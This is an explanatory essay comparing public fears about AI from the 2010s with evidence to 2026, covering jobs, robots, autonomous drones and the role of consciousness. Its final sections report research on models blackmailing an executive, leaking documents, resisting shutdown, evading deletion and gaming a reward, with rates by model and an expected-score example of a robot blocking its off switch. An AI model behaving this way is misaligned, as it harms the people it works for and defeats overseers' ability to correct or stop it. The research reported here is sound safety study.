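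The most direct evidence comes from employers who cite AI as the reason for a layoff. The bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or roughly 0.3% of the 1.7 million or so people whom US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The count could be too high, because blaming AI sounds better to investors than admitting to weak sales, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that companies decided not to fill.

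AI also creates work. Goldman estimated that construction employment connected with data centres was 319,000 above its earlier trend. That is more than the layoffs, but subtracting one number from the other doesn't give AI's net effect on jobs, because construction jobs are temporary and few laid-off copywriters move into them.

Call centres provide a clearer case because chatbots do much the same work as their staff. Revelio Labs, which analyses workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment worldwide was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. That is a real but slow decline after three years of capable chatbots. It started in rich countries. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the call-centre workers who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less money. Yet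 in the Philippines, a major centre for this work, the industry association said its members had added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times in *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

The other much-discussed case is junior programmers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records for millions of American workers and found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held up. Employment had also fallen among young workers in other occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. One possible reason is that AI replaces what people learn from textbooks more easily than what they learn from experience.

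Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, as technology companies were finding they had hired too many people during the pandemic. Either could have hurt beginners most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they compared workers within the same company and when they left out technology firms, which weakens these explanations but does not rule them out. Researchers at Yale and the Brookings Institution found later in 2025 that the overall mix of occupations was not changing much faster than it had when computers and the internet arrived. Both findings can be true, because workers in their early twenties are a small part of the labour force.

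Undergraduate enrolment in computer science in the US fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, and Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) linked the drop to the loss of entry-level work. In a few years, there will be fewer beginners in programming jobs partly because fewer people applied.

It is therefore still unclear whether Americans' fears about the amount of job loss were justified. The 72% of respondents in Monmouth's poll gave no date for the losses, and the losses researchers can link to AI are so far small and concentrated in a few occupations.

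### The order was wrong

The ranking has held up much worse. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, would let a person do it in half the time with no loss of quality. By its estimates, writers, translators and mathematicians were among the most exposed, while dishwashers and short-order cooks had no exposed tasks. *Working with AI* (2025), a Microsoft study of what people did in 200,000 conversations with the company's chatbot, also placed translators and writers near the top. Exposure indicates where AI can do the work, but an exposed job won't necessarily disappear, since a faster translator may simply translate more.

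The table sets some of Frey and Osborne's probabilities beside this later evidence.

| Occupation | Probability of automation, 2013 | Evidence from 2023 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-order cooks | 94% | No tasks exposed to language models |
| Dishwashers | 77% | No tasks exposed to language models |
| Customer service representatives | 55% | Call-centre employment 5.3% below its peak |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% | Among the most exposed |
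| Graphic designers | 8% | Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs |
| Mathematicians | 5% | Among the most exposed |
| Software developers (applications) | 4% | Employment of the youngest down nearly 20% |
| Writers and authors | 4% | Among the most exposed |

The comparison is a little unfair to Frey and Osborne, whose figures refer to machines taking over an entire occupation. No creative profession has disappeared, and most of the work in the lower half of the table still involves people. They also wrote that "even the work of software engineers may soon largely be computerisable", which was a better forecast than the 4% their program calculated for that job. They recognised that handling objects was hard for machines, but expected steady progress to reduce that barrier first, with creative and social work not automated until a second wave.

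The ranking failed as a prediction of which work AI would learn first, although routine office work, such as answering standard customer queries, was among the first affected. AI could write a passable sonnet, draw an illustration and fix a program before it could clear a table in an unfamiliar kitchen. The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in 1988 that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old.

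Frey and Osborne's own argument explains much of this. They said computers could take over almost any task once there was enough data, and the internet turned out to hold a huge supply of essays, pictures, conversations and code. It has far less data on how hard a hand should grip a wet glass, so robot developers have had to collect much of it themselves.

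## Robots as soldiers, drivers, nurses, miners and plant operators

Many people had long pictured dangerous AI as a machine with hands, although robot developers in 2026 were still collecting data on how to grip a wet glass. A quarter of the Britons who described AI for Cave and colleagues mentioned robots. Some time after 2015, the IT company SQS asked 2,000 British adults how close the world was to films in which intelligent robots malfunction and kill people. According to IBTimes UK's *Rise of the Terminator?*, 62% thought such a scenario likely or very likely. Because the question mentioned robots, the answers show how plausible people found them, not how often they came to mind.

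Monmouth's 2015 poll allows a better test. Interviewers described five jobs that intelligent machines might do and asked whether having machines do each one was a good or bad idea. The table gives the share who said "bad idea".

| Job for an intelligent machine | All adults | Had heard a lot about AI | Had heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving local delivery trucks | 67% | 48% | 78% |
| Nursing bedridden patients, including diagnosis and medicine | 65% | 56% | 71% |
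| Making safety decisions at a nuclear plant | 60% | 49% | 66% |
| Choosing targets as an armed drone | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| Risky work such as coal mining | 20% | 11% | 25% |

People who had heard more about AI objected less to everything except the drones. More Americans opposed the delivery truck than the armed drone, perhaps because the truck would drive down their own street. The question also described drones that could already "distinguish between enemy combatants and civilian bystanders", which is the hardest part of the job.

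"A bad idea" is a value judgement, so events can't settle it, but they can show whether machines now do each job and whether they do it badly enough to justify the distrust.

### Mines came first

Mines were already using driverless trucks when Monmouth conducted its poll. The mining company Rio Tinto began using them in Western Australia in 2008. By early 2018 they had moved a billion tonnes of ore and waste, and the company reported no injuries caused by them. In 2025 the Chinese power company Huaneng began using about 100 driverless electric trucks at an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia.

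A mine is an easy place for a robot to work because the company owns the roads, can fit a transmitter to every vehicle and keeps strangers out. Accidents still happen. In 2014, a driverless truck at a mine in Western Australia collided with a water cart driven by a person. Underground, cutting machines can steer themselves along a coal face, but people still go down to maintain them and secure the roof.

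Robots therefore now do part of this job, and the public's approval looks sound, because taking the driver out of the cab protects that driver even if the machine drives no better than a person. On a public road, however, most of the people at risk are outside the vehicle and never agreed to take part.

### Driving on public roads

Driverless delivery vehicles have arrived too, mostly in China. Nikkei Asia's *China races ahead in robovans even as autonomous delivery challenges remain* describes vans that carry parcels to a Shenzhen railway station after the evening rush. They follow a fixed route, play a recorded request to keep two metres away, and stop if someone walks in front. The Chinese manufacturer Neolix has deployed more than 21,000 such vehicles in over 15 countries, according to AutoTechInsight's *Neolix eyes European retail market with autonomous delivery vehicle*. By August 2026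 its chief executive was citing 27,000 vehicles and 220 million kilometres driven, Internet Info Agency (2026) reported. These company figures do not include crashes.

The best safety data concern passenger cars run by Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, compared these cars with human drivers. The comparison is difficult because self-driving companies have had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the researchers addressed this by removing duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then using each report to judge whether an ordinary driver would have told the police. They judged that drivers would have reported only 22% of the remaining 736 crashes, which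 involved several companies.

Between 2021 and 2024, Waymo cars with nobody driving covered about 50 million miles and were involved in 64 of those crashes. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The overall reduction was much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), and there was no reduction in Austin, where the cars drove few miles. IIHS could not calculate a rate for any other company, because only Waymo discloses how far its cars drive without a human.

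Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 50 crashes causing serious injury or death, while Waymo's cars had about three. The company chose the method, but it identifies the public crash reports it used, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The human figure includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it is a fair measure of today's roads but a low standard for a machine. Deaths are still too rare to compare separately, since the US has only a little over one road death per 100 million miles.

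Waymo's human benchmark also excludes freeways, where the company ran into trouble. In November 2026 California ordered Waymo's cars off the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

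Earlier that month the federal road-safety regulator had asked whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from driving past school buses that were letting children on or off. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* notes that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. Crash rates don't reflect this kind of danger until somebody gets hurt. Unlike one driver's carelessness, a fault in Waymo's software can affect every car that runs it.

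There is far less evidence on heavy trucks. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks in the southern United States, told shareholders that it had logged more than 250,000 driverless miles with a perfect safety record, TechSpot reported in 2026. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers on city streets is 3.91 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, human drivers would average about one injury crash in 250,000 miles, and would have none about 38% of the time. Aurora could therefore have a clean record even if its trucks drove no better than people, particularly as motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets.

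Only 28% of the people in SQS's survey expected driverless cars to be safer than human drivers. Distrust was reasonable in 2015, because nobody had shown that driverless vehicles were safe, and some companies later justified it. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise driverless car dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. On city streets, however, Waymo's cars have so far proved safer than human drivers, as the 28% expected. It is still unclear whether the same will be true of driverless delivery vans and lorries.

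### Drones that choose their targets

Under American policy, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Most drones in Ukraine don't meet this definition. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that drones fly about 80% of strike missions on both sides of the war. But sending one small attack drone to its target typically takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack.

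The weak point of a remotely piloted drone is its radio link, which the enemy can jam and hills can block. An NPR reporter watched a Ukrainian company test one solution (*How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, 2026). A pilot steers the drone, selects a target on a screen and lets go of the control stick. A small onboard computer, trained on combat footage, recognises the target and can fly the last 500 metres by itself. The drone no longer needs a signal at that point, so jamming the link doesn't stop it.

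Autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to a CSIS estimate quoted in Breaking Defense (2025). An army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten, which is a strong reason to adopt the technology whatever the public thinks. The technology was still rare in 2024, when Ukraine produced about two million drones and bought 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, The Decoder reported.

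In that system a person still picks the target. Several reports describe drones that pick their own:

- Ten Ukrainian drones reportedly cut their communications near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them with no human decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to a Ukrainian drone developer, and the government has not confirmed it.
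- In October 2025 Ukrainian forces intercepted a Russian V2U, a drone that identifies and selects targets itself, according to Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*.
- Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that guide themselves. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can also find and attack targets without an operator.

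CSIS contradicts itself, stating that nobody has fielded full autonomy on the drone itself and then concluding that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Armies have probably used fully autonomous weapons, but not yet widely. There is no good evidence for the other half of Monmouth's scenario, a drone that can reliably tell a fighter from a bystander. The Ukrainian company's tester said its drone recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects, which is a much easier task.

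Robot soldiers on the ground are mostly remote-controlled vehicles. Ukraine's ground vehicles completed over 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, but the count in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026) includes supply runs and the evacuation of the wounded.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons before 2010. He argued that a machine feels no fear or anger and so might obey the laws of war better than a frightened soldier. Critics reply that those laws require judgements about context, such as whether an armed man is surrendering or whether a target is worth the likely civilian deaths. It is also unclear who would answer for a mistake, since the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander could each blame another. Arkin's claim could be tested, but no army has published figures on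 how often autonomous drones attack the wrong people, and soldiering has the least public safety data of Monmouth's five jobs.

Governments are divided as well. On 21 November 2026 the countries in a UN arms convention agreed to develop rules for autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the US, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). Any of the convention's 128 members can block an agreement because it works by consensus, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The 54% who called these drones a bad idea in 2015 therefore have many governments on their side, though the governments with the most advanced weapons mostly disagree.

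### Nurses and reactors without robots

Robot nurses were about as unpopular as driverless trucks in Monmouth's poll. In a 2013 British survey, 90% said they would be uncomfortable with a robot looking after children or elderly parents, according to Robohub. Three years later, 53% would not trust a robot to perform surgery, but 49% wanted robots to do household tasks for elderly or disabled people.

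No hospital has replaced its nurses with robots that diagnose patients and give them medicine, but separate devices do parts of the job. When Monmouth asked its question, Johnson & Johnson was already selling Sedasys, a machine that sedated patients during colonoscopies and reduced the dose if their breathing weakened. Anaesthetists had opposed it, few hospitals bought it, and the company withdrew it in 2016.

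Later that year American regulators approved an insulin pump that measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar every few minutes and adjusts the background dose. Sue Brown and colleagues tested a more advanced system in a trial of 168 patients in 2019. Users' blood sugar was in the healthy range 71% of the time, up from 61% before the trial, while the comparison group stayed at 59%. The pump handles one drug and soon gets a reading that shows whether the dose was right.

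Diagnosis from hospital records has been harder. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues found that a widely used program for warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases and raised alarms for 18% of all patients. The term "robotic nurse" covered both this program and the pump, but distrust was justified only for the program.

Nuclear plants had in a sense handed safety decisions to machines long before 2015. A reactor's protection system shuts it down automatically when a measurement such as pressure crosses a fixed limit. Suppose four sensors measure the pressure and any two can trigger a shutdown. The system misses a real emergency only if at least three fail at once. If each fails independently one time in a hundred, the chance of that is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴, or about four in a million. Operators can also make an accident worse by overriding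 an automatic system. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling started automatically and the operators turned it down, which contributed to the partial meltdown.

Four copies of the same neural network would not give this protection, because an unusual reading that caused an error in one would cause the same error in all of them. Engineers also find it much easier to check a fixed limit than millions of weights. No operator has publicly reported giving a learned model control of a reactor's safety functions, although plants have begun to use AI for tasks such as searching technical documents. The 60% who objected were probably imagining a machine that thinks, and if so, the industry has so far agreed with them.

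Richard Scherl, the computer scientist Monmouth consulted, was also wary of letting programs make crucial decisions alone, but he expected programs to be very helpful to the people making those decisions. In 2026, most AI in hospitals and nuclear plants does help people make crucial decisions rather than making them alone.

### Why software came before bodies

Moravec explained in 1988 why it is so hard to give machines the abilities of a small child. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these abilities so much that people hardly notice the effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, so people find it difficult and admire it. People judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels to them, which is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

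Moravec's account explains why programmers could not write down rules for picking up a cup, but not why robots failed to improve along with image recognition once machine learning made written rules unnecessary. Robots also needed examples to learn from, and there were very few. In 2024 the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a leading model on about 10,000 hours of robot movement, a little over a year. That year Meta trained a language model on text that would take one person about 85,000 years to read without a break. By late 2025 another robotics company, Generalist, had collected 270,000 hours of data, or 31 years.

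Developers can give robots more practice in simulation, where a virtual robot can fall over a million times without damage. This works well for walking and tasks with simple physics. In 2026 Sony's robot Ace became the first to beat elite human players in a competitive physical sport, table tennis, according to Robohub. Accurately simulating a wet sponge or a tangled cable is much harder, and kitchens and hospital wards are full of such objects.

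Mistakes also do more harm in the physical world, because nobody can undo dropping a patient the way a user can delete a bad paragraph. Google started its self-driving project in 2009, but Waymo, which grew out of it, did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020.

Robots improved quickly in late 2026. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, and factories need a higher success rate. If the figure applies to each part, a robot packing one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. General-purpose language models can now also control a humanoid, though less reliably. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis tested them on ten simulated tasks,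 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

### What the picture of a robot left out

The picture of the dangerous robot was wrong if it meant that an AI needs its own body to do harm. There was good evidence against that at the time. In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had got into an Iranian uranium plant and probably wrecked about 1,000 centrifuges by changing their speed. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. People planned both attacks and neither used AI, but they showed that software can do physical damage through machines that others have built and connected. By 2026 AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, as Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed.

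Someone who expected dangerous AI to be a robot would have seen little to worry about in the early 2020s, when humanoids could barely clear a table but language models were learning to write computer code. Picturing a robot also makes an off switch seem a better safeguard than it is, because a program can run on many computers at once and its operators may not know about every copy. However, the public did not object only to robots, since Monmouth's nuclear question didn't mention one and 60% still objected.

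The popular picture of AI as robots was most accurate about weapons, because an attack needs something physical to deliver the explosive. The worry that armies would let machines choose whom to kill was also well founded, though the machines were cheap aircraft, not metal soldiers. Even here, the drone may be the wrong thing to regulate. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, combines reports from drones, satellites and other sensors and helps commanders direct their forces. CSIS expects such software to choose targets and order strikes eventually, and wants the American definition of an autonomous weapon to cover it. Otherwise, a program could select a target and send an ordinary drone to hit it, and the rules would apply only to the drone.

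## Does a machine have to be conscious to be dangerous?

A drone program that picks the wrong target feels nothing about the people it kills, and most people would blame the army that sent it. The more familiar fear in the early 2010s was of a machine that turns on people for reasons of its own. Some people were confident that a machine without experiences could never threaten anyone except as a tool in human hands. Others believed, from films, that a machine would rebel once it became conscious. Both views implied that people had nothing to fear from a machine acting on its own until it became conscious.

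### How people put it in 2014

No known poll of the period asked about either belief, but both came up in arguments over *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines far more capable than people. In November 2014 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a blog post titled *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat*. According to excerpts in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), he thought people who worried about AI underestimated "the enormity and complexity of building sentient volitional intelligence". He wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the "intentionality of a lizard" in thirty years.

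The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had been warning about advanced AI for years, was replying to Brooks as an opponent. Its reply also described the rebellion story, in which an AI grows more intelligent and therefore more human, acquires emotions such as pride or resentment, and begins to chafe under human control. MIRI called this a Hollywood plot and complained that sceptics wrongly attributed it to Bostrom. The reply is therefore good evidence that the story was familiar, but not that it was widely believed.

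In *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords* (2014), Peter Levine, an associate dean at Tufts University, argued that computers were no more likely than tables and chairs to rise up, because they don't want anything. If people rewrote a computer's instructions to keep themselves in charge, he wrote, it would have "no objection". He also considered the reply that consciousness might arise once a machine is complex enough. He answered that a mouse could feel fear and his laptop could not, so consciousness must be something other than advanced processing.

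### Searle's argument

Levine was summarising the philosopher John Searle, who had reviewed Bostrom's book in the 9 October 2014 issue of The New York Review of Books. Searle's argument has four steps.

1. A computer program manipulates symbols according to rules, and doing that is not enough to produce consciousness.
2. Without consciousness, a machine has no real beliefs or desires.
3. Malice is a kind of desire, so a machine without consciousness has no real malice.
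4. There is therefore no real danger that superintelligent computers will attack people "all by themselves".

Searle based the first step on the Chinese room, a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the shapes in the book and copies out the shapes it prescribes. If the book is good enough, the people outside will think they are talking to a Chinese speaker, although the man understands none of the conversation. Searle thought a computer running a program is in the same position.

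Searle did accept that people could do great harm with computers. It was easy to imagine, he wrote, that a conscious person might program robots to kill everyone in sight. He also didn't think that only flesh can be conscious. In an earlier letter to The New York Review of Books, replying to a 1990 article, he rejected the idea that a computer lacks consciousness because it contains transistors and not neurons. He thought a conscious machine would need whatever causal powers the brain uses to produce consciousness. Ned O'Gorman explained the point in The Hedgehog Review (2014) with Searle's own comparison between an artificial heart, which pumps blood, and a computer model of a heart, which does not.

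### The chess program's desire to win

Most critics of Searle attack the Chinese room, but the mathematician Olle Häggström accepted it and still rejected Searle's conclusion in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*. He put "z", for zombie, in front of every mental word. Even if a computer has no desires, it can have z-desires, the internal structures that make it behave as if it wanted something. Searle had granted that a program might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. A person can come to want to wipe out humanity, so such a program must be able to form the matching z-desire.

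Häggström's second example is a strong chess program, a kind of machine that already existed. Like Samuel's checkers program, it adjusts its scoring formula by playing against itself. It may come to give a high score to positions with both rooks on the same file, though no programmer told it to. It then has a z-desire to put its rooks there, which serves its z-desire to win, and it is just as likely to win as if it had feelings.

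The argument therefore fails between the third step and the fourth, where it moves from a claim about the machine's inner states ("no real malice") to a claim about its behaviour ("no danger"). Searle would have to show that only felt desires can make a machine choose a harmful action, but the chess program shows that unfelt desires can make it choose a winning move. He had also conceded that a computer without consciousness can fly a plane. Hibbard (2014) made the same objection more bluntly in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, writing that the danger lies in a machine's behaviour and that consciousness is irrelevant to it.

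Searle could reply that people gave the chess program its goal of winning, so any harm it did would be an accident or misuse, not an uprising. That is a fair point about blame, but it doesn't make the harm less likely. Someone who has ruled out every danger except deliberate misuse won't look for well-meant goals that go wrong.

### Why almost any goal could lead to trouble

The people Searle was answering had based their warnings on how a machine would pursue its goals, not on malice. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a system able to plan will resist being switched off and try to acquire resources, whatever its goal is, unless its designers take care to prevent this. Bostrom developed the idea that very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones, which researchers now call instrumental convergence. In his best-known example,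 a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips gets rid of humanity because people might stop it and because it can use their resources. His definition of superintelligence deliberately left open whether such a machine has experiences.

A program can resist being switched off without having a survival instinct. Suppose a delivery robot scores 1 if a parcel arrives and 0 if it doesn't. It succeeds 90% of the time if nobody switches it off, but there is a 20% chance that somebody will. Its expected score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it can block the off switch, and the time this takes lowers its chance of success to 88%, its expected score from doing so is 0.88. A program that picks the option with the higher expected score will therefore block the switch. The designers can fix this by subtracting points for blocking the switch. Any penalty above 0.16 is enough in this example, but it has to cover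 every way of avoiding shutdown, including ways the designers haven't thought of.

The same applies to resources, since more money or computing power raises the chance of success at most tasks. In a reply to Brooks that MIRI quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell added that if a goal mentions only some of the things people care about, a powerful optimiser will often push the others to extremes. For example, a car programmed only to reach the airport as fast as possible could drive in a way that makes its passengers sick. Russell wrote that the main concern was "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

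In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of Omohundro's claim about shutdown. A machine that is switched off ends in one outcome, while a machine that stays on can still reach many others. If there are ten possible outcomes, one of them shutdown, and a machine's favourite is equally likely to be any of them, it has a reason to stay on nine times out of ten.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that a system's goals are picked at random. Developers don't pick them that way, and they can train a system to accept correction. The argument also assumes a system that looks ahead and compares outcomes consistently, which the programs of 2014 hardly did. It shows that trouble is likely if developers take no precautions, but only experiments can show what trained systems do.

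### The boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early example of a program pursuing the wrong goal. The company trained the program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress round the course, but the researchers assumed that a program that scored well would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20% more than human players on average.

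Few people would say that this program was conscious or that it resented the race. Its training gave it a z-desire for points because the researchers measured points, although they wanted something else. The result was harmless, but a program that controlled real boats could have the same fault.

The boat example supports Russell's point about badly chosen goals but not Omohundro's claim about shutdown. The program could only steer, so it could not interfere with its developers. Researchers could not test Omohundro's claim until there were AI agents that could read documents and send messages.

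### Blackmail in an invented company

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers the role of managing email at fictional companies, with the ability to send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the model learns from the emails that an executive is about to replace it and that he is having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model tried to blackmail him. In another scenario, the model can leak confidential documents to a rival company.

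They varied whether the model faced replacement and whether its goal conflicted with the company's plans. The table shows the results for six of the models, with 100 runs in each case.

| Model | Blackmail: no threat, no conflict | Blackmail: replacement only | Blackmail: replacement and conflict | Leak: conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 86% | 96% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 78% | 95% | 100% |
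| Grok 3 Beta | 0% | 51% | 80% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 66% | 79% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | about 0% | 80% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | about 0% | 15% | 6% |

The first column shows that the models did not blackmail people merely because they had the chance. The last column shows that models leaked documents even without a threat to themselves. In that version, the emails guaranteed that nobody would shut the model down, yet all 16 models leaked documents at least some of the time. Direct instructions not to do such things only cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

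GPT-4.1 behaved much as Omohundro's argument predicts. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the "replacement only" case, where nothing would be lost by the change because it had no assigned goal and the new system would have the same priorities. When the new system would work against its goal, it blackmailed in 80% of runs. Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit the argument nearly as well. It blackmailed in 86% of runs even when its successor would carry on the same work, so something besides the pursuit of a goal was affecting the result. Some models reasoned that the executive's assurances could not be trusted, and others simply wrote that self-preservation was critical.

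### Were the models acting out a story?

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argued that researchers were reading too much into such results. It compared them with 1970s experiments in which scientists believed that apes had learned human language, until one of the scientists reviewed the recordings and found that trainers had been prompting the animals without realising it. The paper also pointed out that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching the goal. If the model was playing a role, its behaviour doesn't show that it has harmful motives or predict what it will do in other settings.

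They also objected to how such experiments frame ordinary confusion. If researchers tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to shut down, the instructions conflict, and the model will sometimes follow the wrong one. A model told to recommend one dessert but given information that another is better may waver in the same way, and nobody would find that alarming.

Anthropic had acknowledged much of this. Its researchers adjusted the scenarios to make harmful behaviour more likely, and in 2025 they knew of no such case in real use. A small replication also gives the sceptics some support. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran the blackmail and leaking scenarios 48 times on four models, and none of them blackmailed anyone or leaked anything. But the scenarios had been public for months by then, so developers could have trained newer models to handle them.

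Anthropic's later research supports the story explanation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that most of the company's safety training had used ordinary conversations, which did not teach the model how to behave when it could take actions. The model treated the scenario with the invented company as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. Its training text included a good deal of science fiction about rebellious machines. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Further training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about the character Anthropic wanted Claude to have cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Training on conversations in which the model advised people about their ethical dilemmas brought misaligned behaviour in these tests close to zero.

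If this explanation is right, old stories about machines that rebel helped to produce the behaviour they describe, and the models did not need to become conscious. According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic has since reported that its models stopped blackmailing people in this test from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards. That is progress, though Kutasov and colleagues warn that Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on very similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training.

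However, an AI agent that is acting out a story can still do harm. An agent playing a villain may have a working email account, and if it sends a harmful message, the recipient is no less harmed because the agent was playing a role. The sceptics' strongest point is about how often this would happen outside a test, which the 2025 study could not establish.

In a test where Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive, researchers asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. In the 65% of 500 runs where it said it was in a test, it blackmailed the executive 6.5% of the time. In the 21% where it said the situation was real, it did so 55% of the time. This counts against the idea that models misbehave only because they think they are being tested. But a model's written reasoning does not always drive its actions, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

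### Less theatrical tests

Later experiments left out the affair and the deadline. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted an instruction to stop into records of AI agents doing ordinary programming work, then looked at what the agents did next. They ran 63,000 of these tests on seven models and gave the agents a way to check that the instruction was genuine. Agents failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of work. The highest failure rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks.

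The agents' explanations were mostly dull. Some said that the task came first or was nearly finished, and others doubted that the instruction was real. One model hurried to finish after receiving a budget warning that included an order to stop. An agent that keeps working because its task isn't done is a modest version of what Omohundro predicted, though nothing in these tests resembles a rebellion.

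Doubting an instruction to stop can also be sensible, because anyone who can get text in front of a system that obeys every such instruction can switch it off. When the researchers removed the means of checking and hid a fake stop instruction in the agents' working files, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed it in 26 of 32 cases, while Qwen never did.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates with a harder test. A simulated person gives the agent a decision about its own future, such as whether to accept deletion or report its own mistake, and leaves it to act. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents tried to prevent or delay the required outcome in 26.4% of cases, ranging from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The definition is broad, since it includes arguing before complying and handing the decision back to the person. But in 70% of all the cases counted, the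 required outcome never happened, and often the agent had promised to take a step and then didn't.

The difference between the two studies is not surprising, because it is easier for an agent to follow an order to stop than to make an open decision against its own interests. Zhang and colleagues also designed most of their scenarios to pressure the agent. When they replaced permanent deletion with restriction, the share of runs in which the agent blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. Levine's prediction that computers would have "no objection" to such changes was wrong about their behavior, though they may still feel no objection.

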